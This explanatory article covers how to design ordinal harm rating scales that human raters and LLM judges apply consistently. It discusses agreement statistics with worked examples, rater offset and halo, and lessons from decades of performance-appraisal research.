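# Designing ordinal harm rating scales that human and model raters apply consistently

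## What is an ordinal harm scale, and what counts as applying it consistently?

An ordinal harm scale is a set of levels for recording how severe a harm is, from trivial to disastrous. "Ordinal" means that the levels are ranked, but the distances between them need not be equal. People who work on AI safety use these scales to rate model outputs, such as a chatbot's answers to dangerous requests, and incidents in which an AI system has already hurt someone. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, for instance, uses one for reported incidents.

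Here is a constructed example with five levels, for incidents that involve an AI assistant.

| Level | Description | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | Annoyance or lost time, nothing else | The assistant gives the wrong opening hours for a shop |
| 2 Minor | A loss that the person can put right alone | A wrong refund rule costs a customer $40 |
| 3 Moderate | Harm that takes outside help to put right but leaves no lasting effect | Bad advice about a medicine puts a user in hospital for two days |
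| 4 Serious | Death, lasting injury or financial ruin for up to ten people | Wrong wiring instructions lead to a fatal house fire |
| 5 Catastrophic | The same for more than ten people | A faulty dosing table reaches many clinics and kills dozens of patients |

On this scale, moving from level 1 to level 2 adds about forty dollars of harm, while moving from level 4 to level 5 adds many deaths. Averaging levels can therefore be misleading. One negligible incident (level 1) and one catastrophic incident (level 5) average 3, the same as two moderate incidents (level 3), but hardly anyone would call the two pairs equally bad.

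A level's anchor is the description or example that goes with it. The rubric is the full set of written instructions: what to rate, the levels, their anchors and the rules for hard cases. Those rules can change a rating substantially. Suppose the assistant recommends a lethal dose and the user spots the mistake in time. This is level 1 if raters are scoring the harm that happened, and level 4 if they are scoring the harm that could easily have happened.

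The rater is whoever assigns the levels, either a person or an LLM judge. An LLM judge is a large language model given the rubric and the item in a prompt and instructed to assign a level. Software then either reads the digit in the model's reply or averages the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. With averaging, an LLM judge can return 3.4 where a person would have to choose a single level. Models normally generate text partly at random, so two runs on the same item can produce different digits.

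Organisations use the resulting ratings in three main ways. A developer might rank two models by the harm in their answers to the same 500 prompts. A company might set a cut-off and send every incident at level 4 or above to a response team. A regulator might check whether this quarter's incidents are worse than last quarter's. An error that doesn't change the developer's ranking can still lead the company to send the wrong incidents to its response team.

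### Repeating, agreeing and matching

People use "consistent" for three different achievements, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

The simplest kind of consistency is a rater giving the same incident the same level twice. This is hard to test with people because they remember their first rating. An LLM judge can be tested by running the prompt again, and its consistency varies a good deal by model and task. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the open model Qwen 3 gave the same judgment on all three runs in 61.3% of cases on MTBench, a set of open-ended chat questions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports 50 runs each with two small OpenAI models, where 44.7% of the variance in scores was noise from the judge and the rest reflected differences between the questions. Some of this variation comes from the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly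 a model picks its words. In Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese school essays three times each, and temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation across repeats, depending on the judge.

Agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same level to the same item. Even trained people can disagree widely. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' law exams on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points.

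Accuracy is how close ratings come to reference ratings set by experts. Measuring it requires a reference set, a fixed collection of items with agreed ratings. Exam boards often mix such items in with the ordinary ones and then compare each rater's marks with the experts'. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) describes this practice. The extra work is worthwhile because agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Eckes (2017) points out in *Rater effects* that raters can agree closely and still be inaccurate, since they may all make the same mistake.

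LLM judges can score consistently and agree with each other while agreeing poorly with humans. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open-weight models score 300 chatbot answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score on all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their correlations with the average of nine human annotators were only 0.28 and 0.34. Disagreement among the humans doesn't explain this, since their own scores correlated at 0.97 on average. LLaMA was more repeatable but less accurate, and scored 23 points too high on average. The two models correlated with each other at 0.53, better than either did with the humans. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found the same pattern on human rights cases, where LLM judges were consistent with one another but correlated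 only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the human consensus.

How well a judge matches a human reference depends on who was chosen to provide the ratings. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers had both rated. The same LLM judge correlated about 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. One crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with those of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not just careless; they were rating something different from what the experts were rating. The experts also had a second round in which they could see each other's first scores, so the gap may owe as much to procedure as to expertise. For a harm scale, a claim that the judge matches human ratings is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who the raters were.

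### How raters go wrong

Raters rarely err at random. Eckes lists several regular patterns, of which three come up again and again with scales of this kind.

Rater offset is a rater's steady tendency to give higher or lower levels than others for the same item. Eckes describes it as generally considered the most pervasive and damaging rater effect. The measurement literature calls it rater "severity", with "leniency" as its opposite. This report uses "offset" because "severity" on a harm scale could also mean how serious an incident is. "Severity" could also mislead readers about the direction of the ratings, since a "severe" examiner gives low marks but a reader would expect a "severe" rater of harm to give high levels.

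In Sunkavalli's experiment the offsets were very large. On a scale from 0 to 1,000, the most generous judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Yet all twelve judges correlated with the human scores to a similar degree, between 0.47 and 0.56. On four sets of English essays that each had two trained human raters, the two people's averages differed by 1% of the score range or less, while the averages of eleven LLM judges spanned 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will spread wider than two people, but the standard deviation, a fairer comparison, was still 8 to 15 times as large for the models as for the human pair. These figures come from essays and may not hold for harm ratings, but the mechanism is not specific to essays.

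Central tendency is a rater's habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, for example by rating catastrophes 4 and trivial complaints 2. Sunkavalli looked for a related pattern in the English essays and found that every judge was relatively generous to weak essays and harsh on strong ones in two of the four sets. The pattern was absent in the third set and reversed in the fourth. Adding the same number to every rating does not correct the pattern, because the error at the top of the scale differs from the error at the bottom.

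Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression influences ratings that should be separate. It can arise only when the rubric has several questions. For example, if raters score physical injury, financial loss and the number of people affected, a gruesome injury may also raise the financial loss score. When Sunkavalli requested each sub-score in a separate call to the model, rather than all in one reply, the halo measure fell by about half (the median across six cheap models went from 0.31 to 0.16). It is still unclear whether LLM judges show more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that they might, but a better-matched one suggested that they show less.

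### What the agreement statistics measure

Suppose three raters apply the five-level scale to five incidents, P to T.

| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Rater B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Rater C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Rater B always rates incidents one level higher than rater A. Rater C gives the same levels as A for the first three incidents and swaps A's levels for the last two. Whether B or C is more consistent with A depends on the statistic used.

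| Statistic | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 60% |
| Pearson correlation | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Cohen's kappa, plain | −0.25 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic weights | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.72 | 0.27 |

Exact agreement is the share of items on which two raters choose the same level. A and B never do.

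Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. The calculation first subtracts each rater's mean, which is 2.4 for A and 3.4 for B. This leaves −1.4, −0.4, 0.6, 1.6 and −0.4 for both raters, so the correlation is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 on a longer scale if B always rated three levels higher than A. Spearman's correlation uses the same calculation with ranks instead of levels.

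Cohen's kappa corrects exact agreement for luck. Write Po for the share of items on which the raters match and Pe for the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each uses each level. Then

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

A uses levels 1 to 5 with frequencies 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, and B uses them with frequencies 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying the two frequencies at each level and adding the products gives Pe = 0 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.20. Since Po is 0, kappa = (0 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = −0.25. Kappa is negative because A and B match less often than they would if each assigned levels at random with the same frequencies.

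Plain kappa penalizes a one-level disagreement as heavily as a larger one, which seems to waste information when the levels are ordered. Quadratically weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two levels, then compares the average with the average expected by chance. A and B are always one level apart, so the observed average is 1. The chance average comes from pairing each of A's five ratings with each of B's. The squared distances over these 25 pairs add up to 77, an average of 3.08. Weighted kappa is then 1 − 1/3.08, or about 0.68.

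de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of Reliability Coefficients for Ordinal Rating Scales*, give an equivalent formula that makes the role of the offset plain:

weighted kappa = 2 × covariance / (variance of A + variance of B + n/(n − 1) × squared difference of the means).

In the example, the covariance and both variances are 1.3, n is 5 and the means differ by 1, so kappa is 2.6 / (2.6 + 1.25) = 0.675. The offset between the raters affects only the last term, 1.25. If the five incidents had been more varied, the variances would have been larger, the last term would have been the same, and the offset would have lowered kappa less. Two studies with equally biased raters can therefore report different kappas because one used more varied incidents. Some statisticians also criticize the method because the weights are a choice. On the harm scale above, quadratic weights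 treat confusing levels 1 and 2 as exactly as bad as confusing levels 4 and 5.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It works for any number of raters and handles missing ratings (Krippendorff, 2011, *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*), which explains much of its popularity in annotation projects. The ordinal version measures the distance between two levels by counting all the ratings from one level to the other and subtracting half of the ratings at each end. A and B together use the five levels 1, 3, 3, 2 and 1 times, so levels 2 and 3 are 3 units apart, and levels 4 and 5 only 1.5. With these distances squared, the five observed disagreements sum to 30.5 and the sum over all possible pairs of different levels is 780. Alpha is then 1 − 9 × 30.5/780, or about 0.65, where 9 is the total number of ratings minus one. Neighbouring levels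 that raters seldom use are close together by this measure, and the top levels of a harm scale are usually rare, so confusing serious with catastrophic harm may barely change alpha.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) splits the variation in ratings into parts due to the items, the raters and a remainder, and reports the items' share. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of it and ask researchers to state which one they used. The distinction between consistency and absolute agreement matters here, and *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) gives both formulas. The consistency form leaves the raters' part out of the total. For raters A and B, the mean square for items is 2.6 and the remainder is zero, so this form gives 2.6/2.6 = 1.0. The absolute-agreement form adds a term for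 the raters, here 2 × 2.5/5 = 1, and gives 2.6/3.6 = 0.72. If a paper reports "an ICC of 1.0" without naming the form, readers can't tell whether its raters ever chose the same level.

Evidence from de Raadt and colleagues suggests that the choice of coefficient matters less in practice than this example implies. In their simulated and real data, the correlation coefficients led to the same conclusion in virtually all cases, and weighted kappa usually did too. They also show that the coefficients differ little when the raters' means and variances are close. That is a fair assumption for people who trained together, but it looks like a poor one for LLM judges, given Sunkavalli's 219 points.

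Agreement is also hard to interpret when nearly all ratings fall on one level, as they will when most of a model's outputs are harmless. Suppose raters A and B rate 100 outputs. Both give level 1 to 94 of them, A gives level 2 to three that B rates level 1, and B gives level 2 to the remaining three, which A rates level 1. Exact agreement is 94%, but chance agreement is 94.2%, so kappa is slightly below zero. Researchers often treat this as a defect of kappa, and *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* explains its own low values this way. The result can also be taken at face value, because the raters did not agree on a single case of actual harm, and finding those cases was presumably the purpose of the ratings.

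Because the statistics respond differently to an offset, comparing two of them can distinguish an offset from real confusion. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, compared alpha with Spearman's correlation for three LLM judges. Judges that differed only in offset would have shown low alpha and high correlation. The two figures were nearly identical, so the judges disagreed about which answers were better. This is worse than an offset because, as *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) notes, simple addition can correct a constant offset, whereas a misjudged order has no easy remedy. Subtracting one from each of B's ratings gives A's ratings, but no such adjustment would correct C's.

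### Ranking and cut-offs

When one rater rates every incident, a constant offset doesn't change the ranking. A and B both rank S first, R second, Q and T tied for third, and P last. If the incidents came from competing AI systems, both raters would name the same system as the worst.

A constant offset between raters can still cause problems. If A rates one company's incidents and B rates another's, the second company looks a full level more harmful only because B rated it. Correcting for this requires something like the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical method that estimates each rater's offset separately. The offset also can't continue past the top of the scale. If A rated an incident 5, B would want to rate it 6 but have to give it a 5, so B's ratings wouldn't distinguish it from S. Comparisons over time also hold only while the rater stays the same. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude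 Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the average score of the same essays fell by 133 points.

An offset does change decisions made at a fixed cut-off, because it shifts every rating while the cut-off stays the same. Suppose the company acts on incidents rated level 4 or higher. Rater A sends one incident, S, to the response team, and Rater B sends two, R and S. B has doubled the team's work, even though the two raters have a perfect correlation and a respectable weighted kappa. If the cut-off is level 3, they disagree on two incidents instead of one, because A sends R and S while B sends everything except P. The effect of an offset therefore depends on how many incidents are close enough to the cut-off for the offset to move them across it, which no agreement statistic measures. The ratings also don't show whether B is raising false alarms or A is missing real harm, and a reference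 is needed to determine that.

Sunkavalli calculated the effect of this at a pass mark of 600 points out of 1,000. Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges, failed 56% of all essays when the human score would have passed them. Correcting the judge's average with 100 human-scored essays cut that share to 10%, but the corrected judge also passed another 16% that the human score would have failed. It therefore still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

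## What did decades of research on performance appraisal scales find?

Supervisors have rated employees for about a century, and psychologists have tried to improve the ratings for nearly as long. *Performance appraisal and performance management* (2017) reviews 100 years of that research and places its peak between 1970 and 2000. The results were mostly disappointing. Some of the possible reasons are specific to workplaces, but others would affect any scale with described levels, including a harm scale.

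### Anchors built from examples

The earliest appraisal scales were graphic scales, on which the supervisor marked a point along a line labeled with numbers or adjectives. The forms gave little guidance on what "good" or "average" meant. The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991) describes decades of studies that found the resulting ratings unreliable, too generous and bunched together. Many scholars blamed these problems on the lack of guidance.

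In 1963, Smith and Kendall proposed printing examples of behavior beside the points of a vertical scale, a format that became known as the behaviorally anchored rating scale (BARS). According to *Construction of Behaviourally Anchored Rating Scales (BARS)* (Spangenberg, Esterhuyse and colleagues, 1989), they reasoned that people almost always treat ratings from different raters as equivalent, so the ratings should be equivalent. The examples were meant to give raters a shared idea of what each scale covers and how good each level is.

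Most of the method is about choosing the examples. Spangenberg and colleagues reproduce a description of it in five steps:

1. People who know the job list the qualities worth rating, such as judgement or self-confidence. Researchers call these dimensions.
2. The same people recall examples of good, average and poor behavior. An editor rewrites each one as an expectation, beginning "could be expected to", so that a supervisor can apply it to someone who has never been in that exact situation.
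3. The researchers assign each example to a dimension.
4. A separate but comparable group sorts the examples into dimensions again. The researchers drop any example that too few people put back where it came from, and any dimension that fails in the same way.
5. Judges rate how good or bad each surviving example is. Their average fixes its place on the scale, and the researchers throw out examples on which the judges were far apart.

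The fourth step is called retranslation, after a translators' check in which one person translates an English text into another language, a second translates it back, and they compare the two English versions. The step would work the same way for a harm rubric. Suppose the rubric has separate questions for physical injury and financial loss, and its writers offer this as an example of financial loss: "A user stops taking his heart medicine on a chatbot's advice and loses his job while he recovers." If most of the second group files it under physical injury, the writers learn that the example will confuse raters before anyone has used the scale.

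Spangenberg and colleagues built such scales for middle managers at a South African drinks company. Senior managers brainstormed 450 examples, which merging and rewriting reduced to 256 across 19 dimensions. Another 25 senior managers then rated the examples, and the team used their ratings to choose 95 for the final scales, five for each dimension. The team mainly looked for examples near the top, middle and bottom of the scale whose ratings had a small standard deviation.

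The middle of the scale was the most difficult part. The brainstorming had produced relatively few examples of average behavior, probably because people remember triumphs and disasters more easily, and the managers disagreed more about the average examples they had. Of the 16 examples for judgement, five had averages between 3 and 3.9 on the five-point scale, with standard deviations from 0.68 to 0.96. The standard deviations for the other eleven ranged from 0.42 to 0.65. Ratings near the end of a scale have less room to vary, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A harm scale will probably have the same difficulty with "moderate".

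The project's administrators also did the retranslation themselves, although the method requires a separate group. That loses most of the benefit, because an example that makes sense only to the people who wrote it will still make sense to them when they retranslate it.

The company's experience also did not show that the anchors worked. Spangenberg and colleagues report that the examples let raters use the entire scale, but across 110 managers the average ratings on the 19 scales all fell between 3.42 and 4.02, with standard deviations of 0.55 to 0.74. Most managers therefore received ratings close to 3 or 4. They may have deserved those ratings, but the study could not establish whether they did.

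### Rival formats

One early competitor to BARS, the behavioral observation scale, lists many specific behaviors under each dimension, and the supervisor records how often the employee does each one. The supervisor no longer has to decide which single example fits best, but does have to remember how often each behavior occurred over a year.

Blanz and Ghiselli's mixed standard scale, from 1972, hides the levels from the rater. Each dimension has three examples of performance, one above average, one average and one below average, shuffled among the examples for the other dimensions. The supervisor marks whether the employee is better than, equal to or worse than each example, and somebody else works out the score. A harm version might scatter "a user loses an afternoon", "a user spends two days in hospital" and "a user dies" through a long list, and the rater would mark the incident as milder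 than, similar to or worse than each. This makes it harder to aim for a particular score. It also exposes careless raters when their answers contradict each other, such as marking an incident as worse than a death but milder than a lost afternoon.

Forced-choice scales go further. The supervisor sees three or four behaviors that sound equally flattering and picks the one that best describes the employee, without knowing which counts for more.

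*An empirical comparison of the relative effects of rater response biases* (1974) is a typical small test of whether these formats beat a plain numbered scale. Thirty graduate students rated three associate professors who had taught them one after another in their first year. One format was a behaviorally anchored rating scale (BARS), another had the same dimensions without the anchors, and the third had dimensions that the researchers had picked in advance. Ratings were too generous on all three. Halo appeared in all three by one measure and in none by two others. There was some sign that the carefully derived dimensions, which the first two formats shared, reduced leniency and brought out more of the differences between the professors. If anything helped, it was the work of deciding what to rate, because the anchors made no obvious difference to the results. With only three professors,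 the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) pointed out in *Rating the Ratings* that which scale format was better could depend on how the researcher defined a good rating. They compared ratings that police sergeants had given their subordinates on both a graphic scale and a mixed standard scale, using the definitions of halo, leniency, central tendency and agreement then in use. The graphic scale did better in nine of the 16 comparisons, the mixed standard scale did better in five, and two showed no difference.

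Two of those results came from the same number, the average rating, which was evidently closer to the midpoint on the mixed standard scale. Researchers worried about leniency would count that in the scale's favor because the ratings were not too high, while those worried about central tendency would count it against the scale because raters seemed to be avoiding the ends. Most of the studies Saal and colleagues reviewed used more than one criterion, but that didn't remove the problem, because each criterion had several competing definitions and the choice among them could reverse the result.

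### The moratorium and the reply

Also in 1980, Frank Landy and James Farr published a review that more or less ended this line of work. Landy later recalled that they had considered hundreds of articles from the previous 30 years. *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating* reports that they found no unequivocal evidence favoring any one format. They called for a moratorium on format research and argued that psychologists should study how raters think instead. Their call carried weight partly because both men had published work on behavior-based scales.

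The next year, Kingstrom and Bass reviewed studies that compared BARS with other formats, but their review did not revive interest in the field. Hoffman (2010), in *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All*, cites the review as evidence that individual raters' peculiarities persist despite attempts to reduce them. The National Research Council describes a general belief after 1980 that looking for rating errors had reached diminishing returns.

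A serious objection to this verdict is that most of the studies behind it never checked whether the ratings were right. They counted "rating errors", chiefly leniency, halo and restriction of range (ratings bunched close together), and assumed that a scale with fewer of them was more accurate. Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012), in *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, call the conclusions drawn from such studies dubious. Later research has found that these errors are only weakly linked to inaccuracy, and that ratings with more "error" are sometimes more accurate.

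A constructed example shows how that can happen. Five incidents reach a response team after an earlier screening, and experts rate them 4, 4, 5, 4 and 5. One rater gives exactly those levels. Her average is 4.4, far above the midpoint of 3, and her ratings barely vary, so by the usual measures she has a strong offset and a restricted range. Another rater gives 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. His average is exactly 3 and he uses the whole scale, so he appears to have neither problem, but he rates three of the five incidents at least two levels too low.

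The measures fail because they rest on unchecked assumptions about employees' true performance. Comparing the average rating with the scale's midpoint makes sense only if the average employee is middling, which Saal and colleagues call "an assumption employers strive to invalidate" by hiring and training well. The measure of halo has the same weakness. A high correlation between ratings of planning and communication may mean that the supervisor lumps them together, or that people who plan well also tend to communicate well. The midpoint assumption would be even less sound in harm rating, since most outputs of a well-behaved model are harmless and an accurate rater would give level 1 nearly every time.

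The objection removes much of the case against better formats, but evidence for them has to come from studies that used a better yardstick. Gorman's lecture slides list several from after 1980 in which format did matter. In one, computer-adaptive scales, which choose the next statements based on the rater's earlier answers, were more reliable and more accurate than either BARS or graphic scales. In another, ratings were more accurate when raters compared employees with each other than when they judged each one alone.

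The people involved thought comparing employees was less fair than rating each one on a scale. This matters in an office but hardly matters for chatbot answers. A bigger drawback for harm rating is that comparisons only rank incidents, while a company with a cut-off at level 4 needs to know which incidents are at level 4.

### Examples judged by accuracy

Hoffman and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether examples on the form help. They designed "frame-of-reference scales," which define each dimension and describe effective and ineffective behavior on it. Under problem solving, for instance, effective managers gather information and consider the consequences, while ineffective ones decide too early or confuse the details.

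The difference from BARS is that no example belongs to a particular level. Hoffman and colleagues had two complaints about BARS in mind. Raters tend to take an anchor as the thing they must find, when it is only one of many behaviors that would earn that level. And they sometimes find that two anchors on the same scale both describe the employee. (Murphy and Constans had also found that specific anchors can bias ratings.)

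The field study covered 321 managers in an executive MBA program. Their bosses and subordinates rated 131 of them on an ordinary form in 2004 and 2005, and the other 190 on the new form between 2006 and 2008. The researchers compared the 25 questions that were on both forms. Nobody knew how good the managers really were, so the researchers used a statistical model to divide the variation in ratings into parts.

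| | Ordinary form | Form with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Variation due to the dimensions | 19% | 31% |
| Variation due to the rater's role (boss or subordinate) | 32% | 30% |
| Error | 50% | 40% |
| Average correlation between dimensions | 0.58 | 0.40 |

Raters seem to have distinguished the qualities better when the form included examples, but this evidence is suggestive at best. The managers differed from year to year, and the revision also changed other parts of the form. The model also fitted the ordinary form poorly in places, with 30% of the links it estimated between questions and dimensions being negative or not significant.

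The laboratory study is stronger evidence because it measured accuracy and assigned people at random. In it, 151 undergraduates watched two videos of a manager meeting a subordinate, one handled well and one badly, and rated the manager on five dimensions. Three graduate students with long training as assessors had watched the same videos and agreed on reference ratings. One group of undergraduates used a form with definitions and a checklist of behaviors. A second group used the same form with examples of effective and ineffective behavior added. A third group used a form without examples but received 45 minutes of frame-of-reference training, in which raters practise on a case and hear why it deserves its target rating.

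The group with neither examples nor training missed the experts' overall level by an average of 0.71 points on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 0.63 for the group with examples on the form and 0.56 for the group with training. On an index of how closely the pattern of ratings followed the experts' (higher is better, and it can exceed 1), the group with neither scored 0.62, the examples group 1.03 and the training group 0.92. So the examples helped raters a lot in telling strengths from weaknesses but only a little in matching the experts' overall level. Training did better than examples on overall level, and the two methods were otherwise about equal.

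That split matters for a harm scale with a cut-off, because raters have to get the level right as well as the pattern. Examples of behavior described only as "effective" or "ineffective" may not help much with the level, since nothing connects them to a 3 or a 4. The study didn't include a BARS, so it doesn't show whether anchors attached to each level would have done better.

Hoffman and colleagues describe their effects as generally small to moderate, which seems right, but they achieved these effects by adding a few sentences to a form. The moratorium had discouraged people from looking for improvements of this size.

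### How much of a rating belongs to the rater

Even with a good form, much of the variation in appraisal ratings depends on who does the rating. Hoffman (2010) quotes two estimates from studies in which several people rated each manager. Mount and colleagues attributed 72% of the variance to the individual rater, and Scullen and colleagues attributed 58%, averaged over two large samples. In Hoffman's own analysis of two popular rating instruments, the qualities that the forms were supposed to measure accounted for an average of 7% of the variance.

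These percentages measure the part of a rater's scores that moves together across all the questions and doesn't match what other raters gave, which isn't necessarily bias. Suppose Ana's boss gives her 4s and 5s for everything and a colleague gives her 2s and 3s. The boss may be generous with everybody (a rater offset), or he may like Ana and let that raise every score (halo). Or he may have seen her excellent presentations while the colleague was waiting for her late reports. When each manager being rated has a different set of raters, the ratings alone can't separate these explanations.

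Supervisors agree with one another better than the 72% suggests, partly because they see employees from similar positions. In a 1996 meta-analysis, Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt found a correlation in the 0.50s between two raters of the same employee. In a newer meta-analysis, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of 0.65 for supervisors, with 0.57 for those rating managers and 0.68 for those rating other staff. A correlation of 0.5 means about half the variance in one supervisor's ratings is shared with the other's.

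Psychologists have argued for decades about what explains the half of the variation in ratings that supervisors don't share. Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones treat it as measurement error. On that view, researchers who test a hiring exam against supervisors' ratings should divide the observed correlation by the square root of the agreement between raters. If the exam correlates with the ratings at 0.30 and the supervisors agree at 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.30/0.71, or 0.42, which makes the exam look more useful. If the supervisors agreed at 0.65, it would be 0.37.

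Murphy and DeShon objected in 2000 that supervisors are not interchangeable, because they see different parts of an employee's work and have different aims when they fill in the form. Disagreement between them can therefore contain information, and when it does, correcting for it as if it were noise makes the exam look better than it is. The designers of multisource ratings have to take a similar view, at least of differences between roles, since there would be little point in asking both bosses and subordinates if every difference between them were error.

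Resolving the dispute depends largely on whether the raters saw the same thing. Two annotators who read the same chatbot answer did, unlike most pairs of supervisors, so it is much harder to attribute their disagreement to a difference in evidence. They may still be answering different questions, as the experts and crowdworkers in Narayanan's study apparently were when they rated identical news summaries. Rubric writers can reduce this problem by stating the question more exactly.

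### Should companies abolish ratings?

By the 2010s several large companies, including Adobe and Gap, had dropped annual ratings. Two teams of psychologists and practitioners debated the idea at a conference in Philadelphia in 2015 and published their arguments the following year.

The team arguing for the abolition of performance ratings called them a failed experiment. Better scales and rater training had brought little improvement, at least inside real organisations, and supervisors still disagreed with one another. The team also thought that researchers had misdiagnosed the problem by assuming that raters lacked skill or tools. A manager who gives everyone high marks gets raises for his team, avoids unpleasant conversations and looks like a good manager. Hardly any company rewards him for accuracy or penalises him for inflation, so he may be able to rate accurately but have no reason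 to do so.

The team for keeping ratings replied that companies judge their employees whether or not they write the judgment down. Many firms that had "abolished" ratings still had managers enter a recommended percentage raise for each person, which is still a rating. The team also argued that written comments without numbers would be even less reliable, and that the modest reliability of ratings improves if several raters in similar positions contribute. Gorman, Cunningham and colleagues (2016), in *Time To Change the Bathwater*, found strong arguments on both sides but thought the debate still contained misconceptions about measurement, and asked the field to re-examine its assumptions.

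Defenders of appraisal have the better argument on whether to abolish it, and their argument applies even more strongly to AI harm. A company that receives a thousand incident reports has to decide which to deal with first, which means using a scale even if nobody has written one down. If the abolitionists are right that appraisal failed mainly because managers didn't want to be accurate, better anchors were never fairly tested in offices and might help more among raters with nothing to gain. Hoffman and colleagues' laboratory results are compatible with this, since the undergraduates had no reason to flatter a stranger in a video. The gains were moderate even there, so we shouldn't expect too much from better anchors.

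### Which failures carry over to AI harm

The pressure that inflates performance appraisals should be weak when independent raters score model outputs, because annotators have no raise to protect and no working relationship with the chatbot, and LLM judges have no career. A company rating its own incidents could easily face the opposite pressure, to rate harm too low, when a level 4 rating triggers an expensive investigation. Hiring outside raters would help with that more than rewriting the anchors would.

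Even without such a motive, raters' scores can be offset from one another. The LLM judges in Sunkavalli's essay experiment had nothing to gain from any student's mark, but their average marks were still far apart.

The other large difference is that supervisors rate from memory, filling in the form months after most of the events. According to the National Research Council, research suggests that by then they have turned what they saw into general impressions, such as "hard-working" or "mature", and that they may work backwards from these impressions when a form asks about specific behavior. Even well-chosen anchors can't fix that. An annotator can reread the chatbot's answer before choosing a level, and a model has the whole answer in its prompt.

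This advantage is greatest for model outputs. Someone who rates an incident usually works from a news story or a complaint, which may leave out the facts that decide the level, such as whether the patient recovered or the bank refunded the money. Even with outputs, the rater sees only what the chatbot wrote. If the rubric asks how much harm the answer could cause, the rater has to imagine what a reader would do with it, much as a supervisor had to imagine what an employee "could be expected to" do.

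Developers of harm scales can also check raters' accuracy against expert judgments, which appraisal researchers mostly couldn't do outside the laboratory. A developer can give the same 200 outputs to every annotator, every LLM judge and a panel of experts, then compare each rater's scores with the panel's. Developers don't have to guess at accuracy from how the ratings are distributed, a mistake that undermined many comparisons of scale formats. Expert panels can be wrong too, but developers can ask them for their reasons.

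Matching a case to an anchor is still just as hard. In the previous section's five-level scale for AI incidents, the example for level 2 is a wrong refund rule that costs a customer $40. Suppose the same mistake costs 300 customers $40 each. One rater recognizes the refund rule and gives it a 2, while another adds up the losses to $12,000 and gives it a 3. Both have the full report, and neither has any reason to favor the company. Rereading the report won't resolve the disagreement, because the scale doesn't specify whether to count the loss per person or in total.

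## How many levels should a scale have, and how exactly should each be described?

A longer anchor with a dollar limit would settle the refund case, but it would only help with cases about money. If level 2 is defined as "a loss of less than $100 per person", then 300 customers who lose $40 each belong at level 2, and the two raters have no reason to disagree. That definition doesn't help them rate the harm to a user who panics over a false medical warning, or to one whose private messages end up in a stranger's inbox.

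The description of each level has to balance breadth against precision. "Significant harm to users" covers every case, but each rater has to decide what "significant" means, and a nurse and a fraud investigator may well decide differently. "A wrong refund rule costs a customer $40" is clear, but hardly any incident fits it exactly. Raters then have to judge how closely their case resembles the example, and a superficial resemblance can lead them to give a similar rating even when the harm was much worse.

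### Anchors that match something the rater saw

In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, Murphy and Constans (1987) had 180 people watch videotaped lectures and rate them on scales whose anchors described either good or bad teaching that occurred on the tapes but wasn't typical of the performance as a whole. In an invented example, a lecturer might ramble for most of the hour but give one student an excellent answer. If the form has "answers students' questions clearly" next to a high rating, the rater remembers that moment and recognizes the anchor.

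The ratings moved toward the anchors. Half of the raters had read the scales before the lectures and half only afterwards. If the anchors had biased what raters observed, they should have had more effect on those who read them first. The order made no detectable difference, so Murphy and Constans concluded that the anchors probably biased what raters recalled instead.

The effect is better established than this explanation of it. The experiment had only about 90 people in each order, and detecting a difference between two effects takes more people than detecting one effect, so it could have missed a modest influence on observation. In *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating Processes*, Cambon and Steiner (2015) cite the experiment and a replication, *Behaviorally Anchored Bias* (Piotrowski, Barnes-Farrell and Esrig, 1989), as evidence that a form can affect observation as well as recall.

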